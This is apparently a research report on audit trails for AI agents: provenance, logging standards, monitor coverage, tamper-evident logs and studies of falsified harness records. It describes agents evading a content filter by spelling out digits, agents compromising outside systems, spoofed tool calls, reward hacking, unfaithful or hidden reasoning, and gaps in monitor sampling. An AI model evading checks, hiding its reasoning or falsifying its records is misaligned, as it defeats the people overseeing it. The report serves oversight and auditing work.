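Even a full transcript may be of little use to an investigator who starts from the damage. If faulty software reaches customers, the company knows which change introduced the fault, but not which of thousands of agent sessions produced that change. Kainan and Hershman address this problem, using "session" to mean one agent run or conversation. In software development, the outcome of a session is usually a commit, a saved set of code changes with its own identifier.

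The commit's identifier doesn't exist while the agent is working, so the harness can't write it into each record at the time. Their proposed process adds the link afterwards:

1. Software attached to the harness captures each session and stores the log where the agent cannot change it.
2. When someone commits the code, the software calculates a digest, or fingerprint, of each session log that affected the commit.
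3. It writes a statement that names the commit, the location and digest of each log, the models and tools, the accountable owner and any reviewers, and then signs it.
4. A registry stores the logs and the statement. Before the code goes into use, a separate program checks the signature and the digests, and blocks the change if the evidence is missing or doesn't match.

In one worked example, three sessions produce a commit that limits how often customers can call an order service. An investigator could start from the commit and retrieve all three session logs. If a tool turns out to be compromised, the company can also look up every session that used it and then every commit those sessions affected.

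The example names the same employee as owner and reviewer. That may be acceptable in a small team, but a company that requires an independent reviewer could find the breach by comparing the two fields. The statement would not show how closely anyone read the code.

Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report on them in operation, so nobody yet knows how often the links would be wrong or missing in ordinary use. They say that a valid signature doesn't prove that a statement is true or that it includes every relevant fact. If three sessions contributed to a commit and the software captured only two, it would sign a statement citing two logs, both digests would match, and the check would pass. To detect the third session, someone would need another list of sessions, such as the model provider's billing records.

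### Where the logging standards stand

If each developer chooses its own log fields, an auditor has to learn a new format for every system. Several standards are meant to help, but they differ in how much they prescribe and how official they are.

ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI system logging. The 2025 draft describes the usual parts of a log entry: a timestamp, the source, the type of event, the data and a severity level. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association VDE, the draft also covers error handling, including failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person. However, the draft doesn't require a fixed schema, and the sample data structure in its annex is not binding. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and still produce logs that an auditor cannot easily compare.

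*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the text of ISO's standard on AI system logging reached its final draft stage in spring 2026. ISO's undated catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists the standard as under publication, with final production steps taking up to seven weeks.

Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a May 2026 draft that went to the national standards bodies for comment. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the AI Act. Companies that follow the European standard can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements only after the EU has formally adopted it.

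Sharif's format is much more specific and requires 11 fields in every record, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. Submission gives it no official standing. This draft dates from 29 March 2026 and was due to expire on 29 September unless its author renewed it.

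Some of its choices would also limit an audit. The model's name is optional. To protect personal data, the mandatory field for a tool call is a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments themselves. An auditor who has a copy of the email can check it against the hash, but without a copy, the auditor can't tell from the log who the recipient was or whether the email left the company. In Nian and colleagues' terms, such a log covers the action, but its fidelity depends on whether somebody kept the original elsewhere.

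Logs under Sharif's draft also record how well the agent has proved its identity, on a scale from L0, where the agent has no cryptographic identity, to L4, where both parties have authenticated each other and the system keeps checking for withdrawn credentials. At L0, the agent's name in the log is only a label that another program could also use. The draft relies on a separate specification called MCPS for the details of identity, under which an authority can issue an agent a signed "passport".

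Many developers already use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces from software. It has conventions for naming the fields of generative AI events. Shared names make logs easier to combine, but they don't require anyone to record approvals. *Traccia* (2026) presents a platform built on OpenTelemetry that adds a session identifier, hashes of the input and output, and a legal risk category. Its review function stores the reviewer's identity, decision and comments with the trace. *Traccia* argues that the running system can produce compliance data without developers writing extra code. For human reviews, this works only if people do them inside the platform.

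### The chain of thought as a record

Harnesses can also save the model's chain of thought. Kainan and Hershman include it as an event in the session log, while Sharif's draft has only an optional field for a hash of it.

The agent's reasoning can help distinguish actions that otherwise look alike. Suppose the policy check blocked the first email because it contained an account number in digits, and the second email gave the same number in words. The tool calls show the change but not what led to it. If the chain of thought reads "the filter looks for digits, so I will spell it out", the auditor has good reason to suspect the agent was evading the check. If it mentions a customer who uses a screen reader, the auditor has an innocent explanation to look into. The company would want to fix the filter either way, but it might withdraw the agent only if it concluded that the agent was evading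 the check.

However, the model generates its reasoning as text, just as it generates its answer, and that text may not describe the computation that led to the action. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. Models have repeatedly done this in such experiments. Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning without a matching change in what it does.

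A chain of thought is more useful to an auditor as a lead than as an explanation. A written plan to get around a check justifies an investigation, even if the plan played no part in the action. A harmless chain of thought doesn't rule out misbehaviour. Some model providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the record should be labelled to show whether it contains the original text.

The harness and tool records are the place to check whether an action took place. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An auditor who read only those transcripts could have been misled about what the agents did.

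### What system events miss

A log can describe every tool call correctly and still leave out the reason a decision went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures arise in the interaction between people and AI systems, such as when it is unclear who is in charge or when the person responsible for oversight does not exercise it. It also argues that conventional logs, which mainly record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together.

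It proposes recording six further things:

- each transfer of authority between people and the system
- the system's declared role and the role it plays in practice
- the points at which a person could exercise oversight
- attempts to correct a misunderstanding
- signs of whether the person and the system share the same understanding
- who owns the final decision

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, one of the paper's examples, the airline's website chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024. A conventional log of that conversation might contain a question, a fluent answer and no recorded error. It would not show whether the airline intended the chatbot to interpret fare rules, or whether a customer with such a question could reach a member of staff.

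The paper's other example, from hiring, shows why the declared role matters. A company might describe its system as an aid that ranks applications for recruiters to assess. If the recruiters never open an application ranked below twentieth, the system is in practice rejecting people. A log of which applications each recruiter opened would reveal this pattern, which no single event can show.

A harness can record that someone opened a file, but the proposal's "observed role" is a conclusion that somebody draws from many such events. A company that writes its own conclusion into the log may write a flattering one, so it seems safer to log the openings, edits and overrides and let the auditor draw the conclusion. The hiring workflow is synthetic, so the examples illustrate the schema but don't establish that it catches more failures in practice.

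Links between records also matter. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of a recording duty and still fail as evidence of oversight if it lacks the necessary links. A list of 40 approvals and a list of 40 emails don't show that each email had its own approval unless an identifier connects each approval to its email.

### Recording everything or choosing

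The international draft makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to log, rather than requiring developers to record everything. It notes that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Developers must explain and justify their criteria for relevant events, so an auditor can at least challenge those criteria. But the draft's introduction also says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, so whoever selects the events has to guess which questions people will later ask.

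Storage cost is a weaker reason to record selectively than it may seem. A company with 10,000 agent runs a day and 100 records per run would produce one million records a day. Sharif's draft recommends at most 64 kilobytes per record. If every record were that large, the log would grow by 64 gigabytes a day, or about 23 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing a full year of records would cost less than $600 a month.

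Logging the contents of files can raise this estimate considerably. If each run reads 20 files of five megabytes and the harness copies them all into the log, the log grows by an extra terabyte a day. Much of that data may be duplicated. Kainan and Hershman's format lets a record refer to a document by its location and digest, so a company can store a file once even if a thousand runs read it.

Conversations create a similar problem. The harness usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step. If each of 100 steps adds two kilobytes and the harness saves the full conversation every time, one run takes up about ten megabytes. Saving only the new part takes 200 kilobytes and loses nothing, as long as the harness also records any text it removes or shortens.

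Logging only a sample of runs saves more space but makes the log less useful for checking rules that apply to every case. If a company logs one run in a hundred at random, a single run that broke the rule has a 1% chance of appearing in the log. The sample can still give a fair estimate of how often a common fault occurs. *ComplianceAtlas* counts both sampling-only logging and logs kept by hand as gaps.

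A sensible compromise is to record every action, permission, block and error in full, but only some of the bulky material, such as screenshots and sensor data. There are still privacy and security reasons not to keep every action's arguments in a form everyone can read, since a complete log of a company's emails, for example, is itself sensitive.

The developer also has to decide what happens when logging fails. The international draft requires the documentation to specify how the system reacts to failures such as the log's memory overflowing. A harness can stop the agent until the log works again, or let it continue unrecorded. A hospital might have good reasons to let an assistant continue, but it could not then support a claim about every action the assistant took while the log was down.

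## What to record about the safety procedure

An agent's log can contain every action in full and still not show whether anyone tested the model before release, approved an exception or dealt with an alert. People and other systems carry out those steps, so the harness doesn't record them. To check whether staff follow the safety procedure, a developer needs separate records, with an entry for each case where a rule applies.

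### The list of cases comes first

If a developer releases a model without testing it, the evaluation log will contain nothing about that model, and every entry in the log may look fine. The omission becomes visible only when someone compares the log with a list of all releases.

That list is the population, and it should come from records that the team under review doesn't write. For agent runs, the developer can use the scheduler's job list, the network gateway's connection log and the bills for computing time, since each can include runs missing from the others. For models, the developer can use the store that holds the trained weights, and for releases, the software that puts models into service. Opening each case before anyone knows its outcome also helps, because if staff create an evaluation record only when they have a result, crashed and abandoned evaluations are left out.

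Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident the company initially missed because its list of transcripts to scan was incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. To save time, it had relied on an AI agent's search to find these transcripts, and the search missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, which a more careful reading of the first 141,000 transcripts would not have found.

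A follow-up letter from US Representative Greg Casar's office asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The question about coverage matters as much as the one about other incidents, because readers can learn little from "three incidents in 141,006 runs" unless they know which runs the company left out.

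### Following one release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier safety frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before the developer adds safeguards. After the safeguards are added, they require a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) or an analysis of the remaining risk. An auditor therefore needs to establish whether these steps took place and in what order.

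The first record for a release is the evaluation plan, which lists the tests, the model version, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. Each attempt then gets its own entry, and if staff abandoned an attempt, the entry gives the reason. If a team ran a dangerous-capability test five times and reported only the lowest score, a reviewer could tell from the other four entries.

The auditor also has to know whether the model that staff tested is the one the company released. A digest of the weights can establish that the model files are identical, but the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards. To check that a deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao would compare the documented identifiers of the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as an approval gate, with those in force. A mismatch isn't necessarily a breach, because someone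 may have decided that a small change didn't affect the test results. That decision then needs an entry too. Zhao also points out that a July 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers documentation only for models and datasets, so it has no defined field for approval gates.

The record of a threshold should include its value, the date it was set, and who decided whether the model had crossed it. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the model scores 54%, and the team raises the threshold to 60% the next day. There may be a good scientific reason for the change, but a reader can only ask for it if the old value is still on file.

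A sign-off should record the policy version, the model version and any outside advice, as well as the names of the people who decided, the conditions they set and the test results they had. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that lets the group judging a deployment seek independent expert opinions, which then become part of the analysis the group reviews. If the group received two opinions and one was unfavourable, the sign-off should list both.

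A waiver is permission to depart from a rule. If it isn't recorded, an auditor may mistake a legitimate exception for a violation. Someone who read only the written order would have made this mistake about the helicopters over Iraq. The record should include the rule, the reason, the approver, the cases covered and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, an exception granted for a two-week demonstration can still be in use three years later.

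Developers should also log changes to training settings, since a change can affect a model long before anyone tests it. @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese trade press article, reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward, for about a month in April 2026. The company's review found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks, misconfigurations and loopholes that let a model earn the reward without doing the task. If developers log who changed each environment, when, and which training runs used it, they can work out which models a faulty environment affected.

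### Coverage by traffic source

After release, the developer needs to know how much of each kind of traffic its safeguards cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the monitoring of the company's own use of its models. The two monitors are AI models that read the traffic afterwards. The security blog ai.rud.is gives the following sampling rates in its summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

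| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

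According to the same summary, roughly half of the tokens from agent software reached the monitor that reads both prompt and output. A reader with only that figure would not suspect that some tool use was sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the rates have probably changed.

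A monitor may process fewer items than its configured sampling rate requires. For each source and day, the coverage record should therefore give the total number of items and the number the monitor processed.

The log should record when each alert was created, which run it concerns, who opened it, what they decided and why, and what they did next. At Anthropic, a second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers for manual review. The discarded alerts need entries too, because a statement that people review every case would be true of those 50 even if the filter had wrongly discarded others.

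### Recording that a safeguard was on

A week without alerts can mean that the monitor read every run and found nothing, or that it crashed, and the alert log looks the same in both cases. A fault can also stop other logging. According to ai.rud.is, the flag that disabled certain classifiers on Anthropic's contractor traffic also stopped the logging of what they would have flagged.

The fictional developer's monitor already has to return a result for every run, including "no alert", which settles most of these cases. To help with the rest, the monitor writes a status entry once a minute with its version, its settings and the number of runs it has processed since the last entry. A separate program raises an alarm if the entries stop. If they stop at 02:10 and resume at 03:25, an auditor knows when the monitor may have been down and can look up which runs ended in that time.

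The count matters because a monitor can run normally without receiving any data. If the signals arrive every minute but the count stays at zero while the scheduler lists 40 finished runs, the monitor is running but not receiving data from those runs.

None of this shows that the monitor recognises a dangerous run. To test this, the developer can plant cases, such as transcripts in which an agent plainly breaks a rule, at times the monitoring staff don't know. Someone outside the monitoring team keeps a list of these cases, checks whether each one raised an alert and whether an employee dealt with it on time, and then removes them from the ordinary statistics.

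Testing a monitor on only a few planted cases puts a loose upper limit on its miss rate. A monitor that misses a share *m* of such cases will still catch all *n* with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For 20 cases, this probability falls to 5% when *m* is about 14%. A developer whose monitor catches all 20 can therefore be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about 14% of cases like these. If it catches all 60 of 60 cases, that limit falls to about 5%.

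Results from testing a monitor are of limited use if the test behaviours differ from those it is meant to catch. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on incidents people had identified, or on models deliberately trained to misbehave. METR considered using its own collection of agent transcripts for such a test, but decided against it after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in the collection didn't closely match those the monitors were meant to catch.

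### Attestations, later documents and system entries

Evidence that a step took place can be a person's attestation, a document written afterwards, or an entry that a system writes as the step occurs. The METR review illustrates the difference. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

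Nothing in this account suggests dishonesty. An attestation records what someone believes, and people can be sincerely wrong about a training process that many colleagues worked on. They can also confirm a step out of habit, as happens with surgical checklists. METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

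A document written afterwards can bring together facts from many systems and explain them, which makes it much easier to read than a log. But its writer already knows the outcome and chooses what to include. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call the review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future work. Reviewers who see only a report can test its reasoning, but they can't compare its factual statements with the underlying records.

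It helps to have the system write entries at the time, when nobody yet knows which facts will turn out to be embarrassing. But the evaluation software can only record facts such as that a test began at 09:14 on a certain model version and ended with a score of 54%, not why a committee found that score acceptable. It makes sense for the system to record the time, the account and the versions, and for a person to add the reason in the same entry on the same day. If someone adds a reason three weeks later, the entry should carry the later date.

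### Decisions in the same trail as technical events

The single trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 has three types of governance event for people's decisions:

- An **Approval** authorises something, such as the use of a dataset, the deployment of a model version or a wider rollout.
- A **RiskWaiver** permits a departure from a standard control, within explicit limits of time or scope.
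- An **Attestation** is a statement, for example that an evaluation is complete or that a team has complied with a policy.

Each event includes the person responsible, the reason or statement, and the models, datasets or deployments it applies to. It also includes any constraints, such as permitted countries or user groups, and references to supporting documents such as risk assessments.

The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to training, deployment and monitoring tools record relevant events, and people enter their decisions. The store layer keeps all events in one sequence, which the tools can add to but not change. The use layer lets an auditor filter the sequence by model or deployment. If a deployment is logged as complete at 14:00 and its approval at 16:00, the auditor can see that the approval came too late.

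Organisations can add a profile, a set of extra requirements for their sector. One profile might require an Approval event before any completed deployment. Another might require staff to record a check for changes in the model's behaviour at fixed intervals, so that a skipped check leaves a gap in the log.

Ojewale and colleagues also built a prototype, an open-source Python library. One component plugs into widely used training software from Hugging Face and records the start and end of a fine-tuning run, its settings, its evaluations and each saved version of the model. Another records requests to a deployed model and the model's responses, but leaves out their text by default. Staff record governance events with a command-line tool, using "approve", "waive" and "attest". It has fields for the owner, reason and scope, and an organisation can change which fields are required. The tool can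 also suggest recent identifiers from the log, which should reduce typing errors.

The prototype is good evidence that such a trail takes little code. It doesn't show whether committees would use one, and Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how developers, auditors and regulators work with audit trails in practice. A developer would have to connect the tool to its sign-in system so that nobody can enter a colleague's name as the owner. If the deployment software doesn't check for an approval, a busy team could release the model first and fill in the form later.

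### What an approval has to name

Suppose a committee approves "the new assistant" on 14 May for a pilot with 200 employees. Engineers retrain the model on 16 May and release it to all customers on 18 May. The log contains a genuine approval from before the release, but the committee did not approve the retrained model or its release to all customers.

Zhao's Corollary 2 addresses this problem for policies that require a person to approve each action together with its effect-setting arguments, the values that determine what the action does. For an email, these include the recipient and the attachment. For a release, they would include the model's digest, the safeguard settings and the user group. If the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, no sound decision rule can return "supported". This applies when only the audited party recorded the approval or when an independent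 record leaves out one of the values.

As in the earlier proof about an email missing from the agent's log, the records could be the same even if nobody had approved these values, in which case "supported" would be wrong.

The gap also exists in draft standards. Zhao examined AIMS, a September 2026 IETF working group draft on identity and authorisation for AI agents. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not its arguments. A log with only those fields could record that someone authorised an email without recording the email's recipient.

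A person can approve a batch of actions in one step, and an auditor can still check the approval if it lists every item or sets exact limits. Zhao argues against having a person approve every action separately, because a long series of confirmations may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a system proposes.

Even a specific approval can't show what the approver understood. The EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and remain aware of automation bias, and Zhao notes that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of either. Recording how long the request was open helps only in extreme cases. Four seconds is too short to read a 40-page evaluation, but an approver who had the request open for 40 minutes may have been doing something else. Planted tests can also help. If approvers reject 18 of 20 deliberately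 faulty requests, that is some evidence that they read what they sign, although it can't establish that they read any particular request.

### The monitoring rule in numbers

The fictional developer has to check the claims that the monitor screened every run in scope within an hour and that an employee entered a decision on every alert within 24 hours. Suppose the status signals show that the monitor was running and its log was complete throughout July 2026, and the records for that month contain the following counts.

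| Count | Source | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs in the population | Scheduler (970 runs) and network gateway (30 more) | The total against which to count screening | Whether any run escaped both sources |
| 968 runs with monitor records | Monitor's result log | The monitor screened 96.8% of the known runs, if each record is a full result within the hour | What happened in the other 32 runs |
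| 40 alerts | Monitor's result log | The number of cases that needed a decision | How many alerts were justified, and how many dangerous runs the monitor missed |
| 31 alerts read in time | Alert system's decision log | Employees met the deadline for 77.5% of alerts | How carefully they read, and whether they decided correctly |

The 32 runs without a monitor record contradict the screening claim. Thirty of them started outside the scheduler, so the monitor never received them. The developer would have calculated 99.8% coverage (968 of 970) if it had counted only the scheduler's runs, and 100% if it had counted only the runs in the monitor's log.

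The alert rate in the monitored runs is a poor guide to what the monitor would have found in the 32 missing runs. The monitor raised 40 alerts in 968 runs, and at that rate it would have raised one or two in the missing runs. But employees who start agents outside the scheduler may use them for different work, perhaps with fewer restrictions.

The nine alerts without a timely decision contradict the alert claim if the decision log is also complete. If each of the nine came from a different run, the developer could still truthfully announce that 99.1% of runs had no overdue alert. That figure counts the 32 unscreened runs as successes, because a run can't produce an alert without being screened.

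The developer can also use the decision log to help explain the nine. If eight arrived on Friday evenings and employees closed them on Monday mornings, the developer probably needs weekend staff. If nobody has opened the ninth, someone should read it now.

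## Protecting the log from alteration and omission

The verdicts on the fictional developer's monitoring rule are only as reliable as the records they are based on. If an employee closed an alert six hours late, someone with access to the decision log could change the closing time, and the alert claim would appear to hold. Well-tested cryptographic methods can expose such an edit, but they help much less with an event that was never logged.

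### A chain of three entries

A hash function computes the kind of fingerprint that the email case used for attachments. It works on texts of any length, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, and ‖ joins the two parts into one text. The table applies the formula to three entries from the alert log. The hashes are invented and have only four characters, while those from a common function such as SHA-256 have 64.

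| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 July, 09:00: monitor creates alert 17 | 0000 (agreed start) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 7 July, 15:20: user 5512 closes alert 17 | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | 7 July, 16:05: monitor creates alert 18 | b904 | 52fa |

Alert 17 waited 30 hours and 20 minutes, so it missed the 24-hour deadline. If someone changed 15:20 in entry 2 to 08:20, the wait would appear to be 23 hours and 20 minutes. An auditor who recomputed the chain would still get 7c1e for entry 1. Hashing the edited text of entry 2 with 7c1e would give e6d3, but the log contains b904. The auditor could tell that entry 2 no longer matches its hash, but not what it originally said.

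Replacing b904 with e6d3 moves the mismatch to entry 3, because the software computed 52fa from b904. But whoever holds the whole chain can also recompute the hash for entry 3 and store the new result, say 1a77. Every hash then matches its entry, and the auditor's check passes. This works on long logs too, since an ordinary computer can process a million short entries in seconds. On its own, a hash chain reveals accidental damage and edits by people who can change one entry but not the rest. It doesn't reveal edits by the organisation that keeps the log if that organisation recomputes the later hashes.

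Digital signatures don't prevent a log's owner from rewriting the log if the owner holds the signing key. A signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a particular text, so the owner can sign a rewritten chain as easily as the original.

### Checkpoints held by another party

Once someone else has a copy of the chain's latest hash, the owner can no longer rewrite the chain unnoticed. Suppose that at 17:00 on 7 July the alert system sends an outside auditor a checkpoint, which consists of the latest hash, 52fa, and the number of entries, three. If someone later edits entry 2 and recomputes the rest, the third entry's hash becomes 1a77, which doesn't match the auditor's copy. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so a single checkpoint covers every entry up to that point, however many there are. The checkpoint also exposes a log that someone has cut short. The chain alone does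 not, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

The holder could be a customer, a regulator or a public timestamping service. A timestamping service signs the hash together with the time, which makes backdating harder. If the service signed a hash on 14 May, every entry the hash covers existed by then, so a developer can prove that it recorded an approval before a release on 18 May. The holder can't read the entries from the hash, which removes most of the confidentiality objections to sharing it.

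Entries made since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten, so hourly checkpoints leave up to an hour of entries unprotected. A dishonest owner might also keep two versions of a log and send different checkpoints to different holders. The holders can detect this if they compare their checkpoints.

### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose a customer wants proof that the log contains the decision on a particular alert. With a simple chain, the developer would have to supply that entry and every later one up to the next checkpoint. This could be hundreds of thousands of entries, many of them about other customers.

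A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, serves as the checkpoint.

To prove that C is in a log of eight entries, A to H, the developer supplies C and three hashes: the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the combined hash of E to H. The customer hashes C and combines the result with D's hash to get the hash for C and D. Combining that with the hash for A and B gives the hash for A to D, and combining that with the hash for E to H gives the root. If the root matches the checkpoint, C was in the log.

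Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ = 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough for a million entries, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

These methods have a long history in computer security. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey assumed an honest owner whose machine an intruder might take over. The machine changes its secret key after every entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who finds the current key can't forge earlier entries. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach allowed for a log keeper who is dishonest from the start. Auditors keep checkpoints and repeatedly ask for proof that particular events are still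 in the log. Storing the log as a tree keeps those proofs short.

Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google developed in the early 2010s, applied Merkle trees to the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Anyone can search the public logs for certificates issued in error. Major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. An operator could apply the same idea to agents. Zhao suggests that the mail gateway check for a valid grant before it delivers an email, and the gateway could also refuse emails that have no log entry.

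### The integrity scale

The four integrity levels that Nian and colleagues propose can now be stated more exactly.

| Level | Protection | What still depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing reveals a changed entry | Everyone with access to the log |
| 1: append-only | The system prevents deletion and reordering, but no hashes link the entries | Whoever administers the system |
| 2: hash-chained | A changed entry no longer fits the later ones | Whoever can recompute the chain, unless another party holds a checkpoint |
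| 3: signed | A third party can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the signing key |

The right-hand column is an addition to the scale, which ranks techniques without considering who holds the keys and checkpoints. Who holds them can change the order. For example, a level 2 log whose latest hash goes to an outside auditor every hour constrains its owner more than a level 3 log whose owner holds the signing key and the only copy.

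Even level 1 would be progress for many systems. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Their own program, Aegis, reaches level 3.

### A valid log with a missing email

In state E, the last state of Zhao's email case, the agent's March log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

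The authorization server has no grant that matches this email. If the agent sent it, it was a violation, but the gateway recorded only the account, so the auditor can't determine whether it was a violation. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which client program sends each email. The firm should also give another party a checkpoint of the agent's log, since without one the auditor can't rule out that someone rewrote the whole chain.

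However, a checkpoint would not have revealed the fourth email. Zhao's Corollary 1 explains why, generalising the earlier argument about an email missing from the agent's log. If an action could break the policy without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, the auditor cannot tell from those records whether it happened, so no sound decision rule can return "supported".

Corollary 3 extends this to signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the entries that the firm submits. If the agent sends an email but doesn't log it, the signed entries and the checkpoint are the same as if it had never sent the email, so they still pass verification. Better cryptography can't reveal the omission, because it applies only to what the agent wrote down.

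Standards can miss this distinction. AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity, requires audit records to be tamper-evident, and the log in state E could meet that requirement. Zhao wants such standards to specify a second writer of records for every class of consequential action and to have operators routinely compare the two records.

### What agent harnesses keep today

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested these limits on working agents. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what it did. A later revision added the strictest tests.

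They first audited 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three kept a log that their own software adds to without changing earlier entries, and one of those logs has a checksum that the same software computes.

A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the last. Human reviewers checked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit covers only the frameworks as published, not any outside records that companies using them may keep.

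Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a passage in which the model appeared to report that every test had passed. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness computed the hashes from the records it had written.

Records also had gaps when nobody interfered. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or includes an argument the harness doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection message. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had sent. Of 412 calls, 37 (9%) were missing.

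The harness had refused at least 35 of these calls, so the gaps mostly concern what the model attempted. They would still matter if staff had to investigate every attempt to use a forbidden tool. Overall, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, even though each of the 33 looked complete. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent.

### How often readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could spot an altered record. They took 115 records of coding runs and made a copy of each with one entry removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Readers then judged single copies without seeing the other version. Twenty human volunteers took part, with three judging each copy and the majority deciding.

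| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% overstates how well it detected alterations, because it also called 42% of the unaltered records altered. The gap between its two rates is about 44 percentage points, the same as Claude's. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so their result doesn't show how professional auditors would do. Cruder alterations would have been easier to notice.

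Omissions were especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues gave two of the models, Claude and DeepSeek, 14 honest aider records and 28 falsified ones, half missing a reply and half containing an invented test report. The researchers asked whether each record was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones (its answer on the other was unreadable). DeepSeek objected to 8 of the records with a missing reply and 11 of the honest ones. Both models did much better on the invented test reports, with Claude flagging all 14 and DeepSeek 11. Those records contained no test output to support the report, which gave a reader a reason to be suspicious.

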